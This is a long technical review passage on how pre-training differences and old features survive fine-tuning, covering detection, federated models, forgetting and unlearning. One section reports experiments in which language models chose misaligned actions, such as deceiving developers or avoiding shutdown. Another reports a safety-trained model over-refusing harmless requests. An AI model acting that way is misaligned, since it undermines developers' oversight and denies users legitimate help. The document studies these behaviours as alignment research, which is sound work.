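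The result also depends on how the network normalises its activations. Detectors train on large images, so only a few fit into memory at once, and batch normalisation works badly with such small batches. A pre-trained network can avoid the problem by reusing the averages from pre-training, but a randomly initialised one has none. He et al. therefore gave both networks a form of normalisation that tolerates small batches. Without this change, a researcher could easily mistake a normalisation problem for a need for pre-training.

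With fewer labels, the tie eventually breaks.

| Training images | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 from COCO | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 from COCO | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 from COCO | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 from COCO | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 15,000 from PASCAL VOC | 77.6 | 82.7 |

For the smaller COCO sets, the researchers chose training settings that suited the pre-trained network and used the same settings for the network trained from scratch. A separate search for settings that suited the from-scratch network on 1,000 images raised its score only to 5.4. This network fitted its training images as well as the pre-trained one did, so pre-training improved results only on new images.

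Training from scratch did not catch up on PASCAL VOC, even though its 15,000 images seem like enough. He and colleagues suspect that the number of labelled objects per image matters, and PASCAL images average 2.3, compared with about 7 in COCO. The total counts are consistent with this. PASCAL has roughly 35,000 labelled objects, fewer than the 70,000 in the COCO set where training from scratch still caught up and more than the 25,000 in the one where it did not.

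The tie applies to one kind of pre-training. Backbones can still differ when labels are plentiful, as the masked autoencoder and MoCo v3 did by 4 points after full fine-tuning on COCO. The experiment also did not measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs.

### A tie that includes random weights

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) claims that fine-tuning cancels pre-training differences. In federated pre-training, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own text, and a server combines the resulting weights. Developers need to know which of these methods pre-train models well.

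The researchers trained 27 language models with 16 million parameters each, 26 with federated methods and one on the pooled data. They ranked the models by perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The pooled model reached 89, which means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 89 equally likely tokens. The federated models reached between 216 and 384.

After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, all 27 models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. The pooled model scored 51.9, slightly below the model with the worst perplexity, which scored 52.5. Großer and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can overwrite or compensate for differences that arose during pre-training.

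Their own control, five networks fine-tuned from random starting weights, points to a different explanation. These networks scored between 50.9 and 52.6 and averaged 52.0, while the 27 pre-trained models averaged 52.2. Pre-training thus added about 0.2 points, less than the 1.7-point spread among the random networks. Since the scores hardly separate pre-trained models from random ones, they can't be used to rank the pre-trained models. On RTE, one of the tasks, every pre-trained model scored between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would give.

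The models clearly differed in perplexity, but there is no sign that the better ones had an advantage on GLUE that fine-tuning could have cancelled. With a frozen backbone and a trained head, scores ranged from 37.7 to 41.4, and their correlation with perplexity was +0.42. Lower perplexity is better, so the worse language models tended to score higher. The paper calls this the highest correlation among its fine-tuning tests, but a useful test would have a strongly negative correlation.

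The correlation under full fine-tuning was −0.28, which has the right sign, but with 27 models a correlation weaker than about 0.38 in either direction is hard to distinguish from zero. Testing a frozen, randomly initialized backbone would have shown whether the frozen scores reflected pre-training at all, but the study includes random networks only under full fine-tuning.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that GLUE scores don't indicate which of these small models had the best pre-training. Perplexity on the GLUE texts, measured without any further training, was a much better indicator. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the original perplexity, so the differences between the models were real and carried over to other text. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because both figures measure how well a model predicts the next token. Neither measures how useful a model would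 be for a task.

Großer and colleagues also continued next-token training on the GLUE texts, and the correlation then fell to −0.43. This is weak evidence of override, because the extra training made the models much worse at predicting the test texts. The pooled model's average perplexity rose from 359 to 2,725.

### Equal accuracy from unequal representations

Yang and Park's 278 networks, which differed only in their pre-training seed, also mostly scored alike on in-distribution (ID) data after fine-tuning, but their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Their final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other.

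In pre-training, the networks learned about 5,175 cities from statements about distances and other geometric relations. Each city appeared as a code, without coordinates, so a network had to infer a map from the statements. Fine-tuning then taught the networks to find the angle between two lines, one from the first city to the second and the other from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test mixed the two groups, so it required a single map with both groups correctly placed.

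Of the 278 networks, 216 failed this test, scoring no higher than 0.205, the threshold that Yang and Park set for real generalisation. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Only 15 networks reached 0.30, and pre-training loss barely helped to identify them. The 27 networks with the lowest loss included two of the 15, about as many as a random choice of 27 would include.

The differences in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy came mostly from pre-training rather than chance in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pre-training seed accounted for 74% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

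#### Moving a representation from one network to another

To test whether the features caused the difference, Yang and Park copied them from a network that generalised well (the teacher) to two that did not (the recipients):

1. They continued the recipient's pre-training on ordinary text and added a penalty, ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖². Here h(x) is the recipient's feature vector for input x after the fifth of its six layers, and h_teacher(x) is the teacher's.
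2. They fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

As a comparison, they trained the recipients to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its features.

| Treatment | OOD accuracy, recipient A | OOD accuracy, recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions, then fine-tuning | 0.073 | 0.073 |
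| Copying the teacher's features, with the penalty kept on | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Copying the teacher's predictions raised the recipients' agreement with it on the most likely token from 81% to 83–84%, but did not improve how well they generalised after fine-tuning. Two networks can therefore make similar predictions and still generalise differently after fine-tuning.

When the researchers removed the penalty before fine-tuning, recipient A's OOD accuracy reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore reduced a useful property that was already present, which is much better evidence of cancellation than a tie between final scores.

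#### Limiting drift to expose the difference

Networks with poor maps could still learn the fine-tuning examples, and Yang and Park suspected that these networks did so by rewriting their features. Yang and Park fine-tuned all the networks again, this time penalizing each network for moving its features away from those of a recent copy of itself. They updated the copy at intervals, so the penalty limited how fast the features could change.

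ID accuracy now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, because networks whose maps did not suit the task could no longer learn it well. ID accuracy also separated the networks that generalised from the others, with an AUROC of 0.95. An investigator without OOD data could use the same approach to look for differences that are not visible after ordinary fine-tuning. The task must be one that the original features can support, because the penalty will also hold back good networks if the task needs new features.

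#### The same test in language models

The researchers repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models with ten published pre-training runs at each of the two sizes they used. They invented people, cities and countries, then taught the models which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For some people, the training data also included the country. In the OOD test, the models had to name the country where each of the remaining people lives, which requires combining two facts.

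The weakest 160-million-parameter model scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.256 with a penalty that kept it near its own features. Copying features from the tenth of a stronger model's twelve layers raised the score to 0.403, while copying from the second layer did no better than the penalty alone. At 410 million parameters, copying from deep layers beat the penalty alone in 22 of 24 settings.

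These results show that features can determine how well a network generalises after fine-tuning, but not which property of the features is responsible. Simple geometric measures of the pre-trained map barely predicted the outcome. The main OOD scores are also the highest reached at any point in fine-tuning, and a developer without OOD data could not identify the checkpoints that produced them. Two networks in the 0.30–0.40 group scored 0.25–0.27 at the end of ordinary fine-tuning.

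### Gains that persist, reverse or reappear in language models

For language models, post-training (all training after pre-training) usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The four studies below vary the pre-training data and keep later training the same or comparable. None includes a control model that skipped pre-training, so they measure whether the effect of a difference in pre-training data survives later training, not what pre-training as a whole contributed.

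#### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They fine-tuned every model on the same instructions and tested it on 20 benchmarks before and after. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after.

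The average correlation was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. A correlation of 0.5 means the earlier scores account for a quarter of the variation in the later ones, so the rankings only partly match. Rankings on science benchmarks stayed fairly similar. Two tests of language understanding, WiC and MultiRC, had correlations below 0.3 at both model sizes.

Two benchmarks had negative correlations in the smaller models, −0.31 for WinoGrande and −0.34 for MNLI. With only nine mixtures, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 in size to be clearly different from zero, so these values don't establish a reversal. A low correlation also doesn't prove that fine-tuning cancelled a gain, because random variation would also reorder mixtures that hardly differed before fine-tuning.

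#### A benefit that appears one stage later

A difference can also be invisible after fine-tuning and show up when someone trains the model again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages:

1. They pre-trained a model with 135 million parameters on web text, in some runs mixing in part or all of a smaller music dataset.
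2. They trained it on the music dataset alone until its loss on held-out music data stopped improving.
3. They fine-tuned it on chemistry texts and measured its loss on the music data again.

After the second stage, the models had nearly the same music loss regardless of how much music data they had seen in pre-training. After the third, the models that had seen more of it in pre-training had forgotten less. Someone who compared the models only at the end of the second stage would have concluded that the early exposure was useless.

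The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw the dataset exactly once. Moving more of the music data into pre-training made the music loss worse after the second stage but better after the third, so the best way to divide the data depends on whether the developer expects anyone to train the model further. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one with other pairs of datasets, and with 1-billion-parameter models.

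They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. Some of its features are active only on the specialised data, with strength β. Pre-training learns a feature only if its strength in the pre-training data exceeds a threshold. Without early exposure that strength is zero, and with a fraction α of specialised data it is

effective strength = α × β

A small α is therefore enough if β is large. In this model, a feature that is exactly zero after pre-training stays zero during later training. Without early exposure, the second stage can fit the specialised data only by changing features that other tasks share, and the third stage changes these features again.

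With early exposure, the network has separate features for the specialised data. Inputs in the third stage do not activate these features, so their gradients are zero and the features stay unchanged. Zero gradients are harmful in the linear model of feature distortion, because the head changes while the features of unseen inputs stay fixed. Real networks can learn new features during fine-tuning, so the theory probably overstates how much depends on pre-training.

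#### The last data before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a similar delayed effect for refusing harmful requests. They continued pre-training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft answers with criticism of those answers. Both versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

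At that point the two versions differed by about one point on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The preference data rewarded general helpfulness, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web-text version and 24.0 points in the safety-text version.

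Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers gave a similar result. Both versions learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct), but refusal rates fell by 16.9 points in the first and 6.1 points in the second. The difference was therefore not due to one version learning less from the new training.

The order of the pre-training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Under DPO, average refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text was enough to remove most of the protection. This is compatible with the music experiment, where early exposure helped, because that experiment mixed the specialised data into pre-training rather than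 confining it to an earlier block.

#### A large difference that survived post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a difference that was still visible right after post-training. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one version, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act as their developers intend.

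The test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25 only because the ordinary model improved.

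In another comparison from the same study, the order of the models did reverse. Before post-training, a model pre-trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. After post-training, it chose them less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They had only one pre-training run per dataset, so random variation between runs could also explain a small reversal, though it is much less likely to explain the 25-point gap.

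The documents had an effect even when they were added only in the final 1% of base-model training. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present from the start. The models trained with the documents scored 2 to 4 points lower than the ordinary model on average across seven capability benchmarks.

### What decides whether a difference remains visible

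Reducing the number of labels revealed a pre-training gain on COCO, but not on GLUE. Großer and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on five of their models with 1% of the GLUE labels. Scores now ranged from 33.9 to 44.7, but models with lower perplexity still did not consistently score higher. Much of the spread came from a single paraphrase task, on which scores ranged from 11 to 76. Such erratic results suggest unstable training more than a difference in pre-training.

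The content of the labels matters as well as their number. Tice and colleagues used over two million conversations in post-training, but the safety examples mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. The 25-point gap therefore shows that the effect of pre-training survived a lot of training on other topics. Training aimed directly at deception and power-seeking might have removed it.

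How much of a pre-training gain remains after fine-tuning can depend on the metric. On COCO, detectors trained from scratch tied with pre-trained ones on the main score, but led by about one point under a stricter rule for how closely a predicted box must match the object. ImageNet labels name an object without giving its position, so pre-training on them may help less with precise placement. In locating points on the human body, which also depends on exact positions, training from scratch matched pre-training without extra training steps (65.6 against 65.5).

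A difference in scores can also survive fine-tuning but matter less than it seems to. The safety-text model of Lu and colleagues kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning, but it also refused more harmless requests. A classifier that rated the answers for harm showed at most a weak difference between the two versions. The surviving effect was a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

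The advantage of one pre-training dataset over another can reverse as models grow, even before fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues compared web text filtered for educational value with ordinary web text. On tasks where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the filtered text raised accuracy by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. The reversal remained after fine-tuning but was smaller. Someone who compared the small model before fine-tuning with the large one afterwards could wrongly blame fine-tuning for the change.

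The amount of other pre-training matters too. Lu and colleagues added their 500 million tokens at three points in the model's training.

| Tokens seen before the added text | Added text as a share of earlier training | Refusal protected under DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs. Adding less text at the earliest point also weakened the effect, which nearly disappeared at 5 million tokens. If the effect depends on the added text's share of the training data, matching the first row's result in a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. The experiments did not test whether that would work.

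**Test data.** The angle task shows how much an ID test can miss, but results also depend on how close the test is to the pre-training data. Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents from one set of test questions and held out a second set. Before post-training, the documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set but left it at 40% on the second, while the documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45% to 9% on the first set and from 40% to 6% on the second. On the second set, then, the documents about misaligned AI had no measurable effect for post-training to cancel.

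## Telling suppressed behaviour from erased features

When a model stops showing a behaviour, testing its output can't reveal whether fine-tuning erased the underlying features or only suppressed the behaviour. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a small language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

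To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. They expected a model without the facts to score close to zero. Their model scored nearly 100% when retraining began within those first 150 steps, and 96% when it began at the end of fine-tuning.

A simple change near the output can cause a collapse like this. Suppose a model gives one French word a score of 5, another French word 3 and the best English word 4. If fine-tuning lowers every French score by 10, the first French word becomes about 8,000 times less likely than the English one, so the model practically stops writing French. But the first French word is still about seven times as likely as the second, so the model's knowledge of which French word fits is unchanged.

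### Three tests beyond the output

1. Train a linear probe to predict the old property from the fine-tuned model's activations.
2. Put the old structure in the context, and measure how well the model predicts something it still produces. For example, a model fine-tuned on English can read a French passage and predict the English sentence that follows. If the passage helps, the model can still interpret French.
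3. Train the model on the old behaviour again, and compare how long it takes with a model that never learned it.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applied the first test to image networks that had learned one task and then another. In one network, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, but a linear probe trained on the network's activations reached 75.9%. A linear probe trained on random features reached only 42.0%, so the probe's own learning could not explain the recovered accuracy. The probe trained after forgetting also relied more on earlier layers than one trained before it, so probing only the last layer can miss what remains.

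A probe can also succeed on something the network never learned. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrained a network without one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and a linear probe still recognised images of the missing category 45% of the time. A similar score for a network that had learned the category and then forgotten it would therefore not be evidence that the network retained anything specific to that category.

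Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore measure how much of the original gain is lost:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after learning the task − accuracy after later tasks) / (accuracy just after learning the task − accuracy just before)

Suppose a network's output accuracy rises from 20% to 80% when it learns a task and later falls to 26%, while its probe accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and later falls to 71%. Output accuracy has fallen 54 points and probe accuracy only 9, but each has lost 90% of its gain. Hess and colleagues found roughly this pattern in networks that learned 19 small image tasks one after another. Only the first few tasks seemed to leave lasting features, and a network that had skipped one of those tasks ended up with almost the same probe accuracy on it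 as a network that had learned it.

### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed suppression and erasure in the same model by training it on an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew exactly. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on for four rounds, which produces 16 tokens. Each symbol at each level has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so the tokens always determine which rules produced them.

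The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token in this language. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The fine-tuning data contained nothing new, and the loss had no special penalty for deleted rules.

To measure behaviour, they let the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. To measure representation, they took a sequence x, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym to get x′, and compared the features from which the model predicts the last token:

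q = average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′) / d

Here ĥ is the feature vector after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and d is the number of features. If q is close to 1, the model treats the deleted pair as equivalent to the kept one. For comparison, they measured q after replacing a symbol with another, which changes the meaning.

| Measurement | After the early stage of fine-tuning | Much later |
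|---|---|---|
| Deleted rules in the model's own sequences | Down from 50% to near zero | Still near zero |
| Similarity q between a kept pair and its deleted synonym | Close to 1 | Falls towards the value for a different symbol |
| Loss on kept tokens after a context written with deleted rules | Close to the lowest possible | Rises |

The second and third measurements began to change at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more steps than the model took to stop generating deleted rules. In between, the model could still read the deleted rules and use them for prediction, but it almost never wrote them.

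Rules near the tokens disappeared from the output first, and the rule at the top of the tree disappeared last. When three rules remained, each level took √3 times as long to disappear as the level below it, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. However, the representations at different levels started to deteriorate at similar times, which suggests a different cause.

### Steady gradients and accumulated noise

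Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady gradient and erasure to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so its update combines a consistent direction with random variation. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is.

If the updates to a weight always have the same sign, they add up directly:

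distance after t steps = η × t

If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels out. The squares of the steps still add up, because the products of different steps average to zero. The typical squared distance is therefore η² × t, and

typical distance after t steps = η × √t

Now suppose that the behaviour or the representation changes once the weights have moved a distance D. Solving for t gives

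steps needed with a steady gradient = D / η

steps needed with noise = D² / η²

With a learning rate three times lower, suppression should take three times as many steps and erasure nine times as many. If suppression originally took 1,000 steps and erasure 1,000,000, they would now take 3,000 and 9,000,000.

Experiments with three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, agreed with this. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by the learning rate, while the curves for q coincided only when plotted against steps multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pre-trained values also grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

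A developer who cuts the learning rate to a third and trains for three times as many steps gets the same steady movement but only 58% (1/√3) as much movement from noise. More of the old features should therefore survive the same change in behaviour.

Ordinary training keeps making deleted rules less likely even after the model has stopped using them, so this continued suppression, rather than noise, might have damaged the representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues removed a wrong token from the loss whenever its score was more than 8 below the highest score, which makes it at least about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q followed the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. This result doesn't by itself prove that noise was the cause, and the learning-rate experiment is better evidence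 for that.

Two additions to training changed how long the representations lasted without delaying the suppression. Weight decay moves every weight towards zero, and the other method moves it towards its pre-trained value θ₀:

weight decay: θ becomes θ − ηλθ

pull towards pre-training: θ becomes θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Weight decay and a pull towards the pre-trained weights both act over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ sets their strength. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is 100,000 steps. Weight decay erased the representations earlier if this time was shorter than the time noise needed to erase them. A strong enough pull towards the pre-trained weights preserved the representations for the whole run, while the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

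Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, derive a similar effect of weight decay for image classifiers. Once training has settled, any part of an old category's average features that the current categories don't use is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it shrinks. Weight decay also keeps the current categories' features from growing too large, which indirectly helps keep old categories separable. Its overall effect on their separability can therefore be positive or negative.

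### English, French and program code

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French. They also compared the model's features for French sentences with its features for the same sentences in scrambled word order. The two became much more similar only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing its representation of French.

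French context stayed useful for predicting English sentences until about the same point. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped little more than it helped a model that had never seen French. When retrained on French from the step 100 checkpoint, before the change, the model recovered the language almost immediately, but from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later it took nearly as long as a model trained only on English.

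The events happen in the same order as with the artificial grammar, but the gap between them is much shorter. One hundred steps correspond to about 3.3 million tokens, so even a modest fine-tuning run could reach the second stage. The experiment used one fine-tuning learning rate, so it doesn't test whether noise caused the loss here. Fine-tuning on French instead of English gave similar results, as did an English–Turkish version, whose two languages share much less structure.

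The results for larger models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on Python code rewritten to use a single style of indentation or text formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases", so the time between suppression and erasure in a large model is still largely unknown.

### Relearning speed as a test

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced relearning as a measure of memory in 1885. A person who can't recall something may still relearn it faster than new material, and psychologists call the difference savings. For a neural network, the comparison needs a matched control, because a model may relearn an old fact quickly just because its earlier training included the names or the question format.

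Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such controls with 576 invented facts and the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Each fact had three training histories: the model learned the fact, saw the same name and the same answer but never together, or learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all the models on other facts for 100 steps before reteaching them the original ones.

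Models that had learned a fact before needed about 0.7 fewer training updates to relearn it than models that had seen its parts separately. This difference is about 18% of the roughly four updates needed to learn a completely new fact. Models that had learned a wrong answer did not have this advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The forgetting was only partial, so the models that had learned the facts were still somewhat better at them before retraining. Their advantage during retraining remained after Zhou adjusted for this initial difference, but it had almost disappeared by the sixteenth update. Measuring only the final result of retraining would have missed it.

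Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. When Luo and colleagues retrained their grammar models on the full set of rules, relearning began to slow while probes could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of those rules, so retraining had more to undo. The models always took longer to relearn the bottom-level rules than a network with random weights took to learn them. They relearned rules at the three higher levels faster than the random network learned them until the representations deteriorated, after which only the top level kept an advantage. These timings come from a single training run.

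Relearning also matters for unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a 6-billion-weight model unlearn a set of texts. With two of the unlearning methods, one round of retraining on those texts restored the model's accuracy on them to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. Retraining on the texts also teaches their content, so this recovery doesn't show that the model had kept it through unlearning. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on examples left out of retraining. Some of Xu and colleagues' models did not recover after repeated unlearning requests with harsher settings, and these models had also lost accuracy on texts they were meant to keep.

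### Task inference and wrappers

Two papers from 2023 argued that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses its abilities. One of them, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan), described forgetting as a change in which task the model infers from a prompt. A fine-tuned model may treat a prompt for an old task as an example of its new one, even though it can still do the old task. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha and colleagues showed that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

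The format of a prompt can also suppress an ability without erasing it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) tested whether models could find a fact hidden in a long text. Most made more errors after instruction tuning when the prompt used the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The paper concludes that the ability remained and that the format biased how the models used it.

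Failing to bring a behaviour back with a prompt is weak evidence of erasure. Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it write the second half. The model used kept rules almost exclusively, but the two halves usually formed a valid sequence, which required working out what the deleted rules stood for. Much later in fine-tuning, the two halves formed invalid sequences far more often.

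The other 2023 paper, Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, proposed that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to count letters in a string, including "a", then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". The network could solve this by counting "a" and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons largely restored its ability to count "a".

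They also trained small language models to write stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. Then they retrained the models to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the two fine-tuned models that started at the same level as a control pre-trained without twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
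|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control learned. The other four fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31–69% of their stories before retraining, so their high scores afterwards are weaker evidence of recovery. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each was calculated from very few stories. The retraining loss is probably better evidence. It fell quickly for the fine-tuned models, to a level the controls never reached.

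Jain and colleagues found weaker traces of the old abilities after fine-tuning at higher learning rates. This fits the later results of Luo and colleagues, since noise damages features sooner at a higher learning rate. The idea of a wrapper may therefore fit an early stage of fine-tuning better than its final result.

Palit and colleagues identified one form such a wrapper can take. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked facts it had already learned. The fine-tuning moved the features of the old facts in a common direction, which favoured the new answers and suppressed the old ones. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

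As fine-tuning continued, the model also recovered old facts without help when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned employers, but not when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A steady decline in accuracy can therefore be mostly due to suppression.

Their experiments also point to a cause of slow loss besides noise. In their simplified model, the features of each old fact gradually drift towards the answers of new facts with similar subjects. This could not happen in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where the fine-tuning data had nothing new to learn. So the rule that erasure takes nine times as long at a third of the learning rate may not hold when the fine-tuning data contain new facts.

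### When suppression and feature distortion both occur

Fine-tuning can distort features overall while leaving some intact. In the earlier two-number example, it leaves the feature of the input (0, 1) unchanged but ends with a head that is too small for it. A new probe trained only on inputs like (0, 1) would learn the correct value, 1.414. A single probe for both kinds of input would fail, because the correct value for the training input (1, 0) is 0.884.

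Training both probes can therefore help to tell the cases apart, provided their scores are compared with those of suitable controls.

| Probe for old inputs only | One probe for old and new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Suppression without distortion |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Distortion, with the old features still readable |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Erasure, or features that a linear probe can't read |

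In a stricter test, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe only on sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences with deleted rules. The probe was nearly perfect early in fine-tuning, so the two kinds of rule still had compatible features. When its accuracy later fell, the features of deleted rules might have changed form rather than disappeared. But the model also became worse at using those rules in context and lost most of its relearning advantage, which makes it more likely that the features were lost.

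In image networks, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that much of the apparent loss of features was a change in their form. Applying a linear map to the changed features restored most of the accuracy on an old task, and the remaining gap in accuracy suggested that the features had been partly erased.

The accounts conflict when their predictions differ for the same features early in fine-tuning. Distortion is more likely if the model gets a poor new head or has to learn new features. Luo and colleagues' main experiment involved neither, since the model kept its output layer and only had to stop using some rules. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the model's features changed early, and it had to relearn that level and those above it.

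Pre-training also affects whether features survive later training. Hess and colleagues' networks started from random weights and lost nearly everything specific to each task. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no loss of probe accuracy in pre-trained image networks, even when later training included only a few stored examples of the old tasks. One plausible reason is that later tasks maintain features from broad pre-training by continuing to use them, but don't use features that serve a single narrow task.

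## Limiting the change during fine-tuning

When fine-tuning removes a useful property from a model, developers can repeat the training with a limit on how far the model may drift from its pre-trained state. This may preserve the property, and if it does, drift probably caused the original loss. However, a restrained model may keep its old abilities only because it has learned less of the new task, so this evidence is convincing only if both runs reach similar accuracy on that task. LP-FT, multi-task tuning and self-distillation, described in earlier sections, all limit drift in some way. The methods below act more directly on weights, features or outputs.

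### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

WiSE-FT leaves the training alone and limits the change afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and then averaged each weight with its old value:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The pre-trained model needs a working head for this, so the experiments use CLIP with a head built from category names. The table gives results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five shifted versions of that dataset.

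| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of these two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
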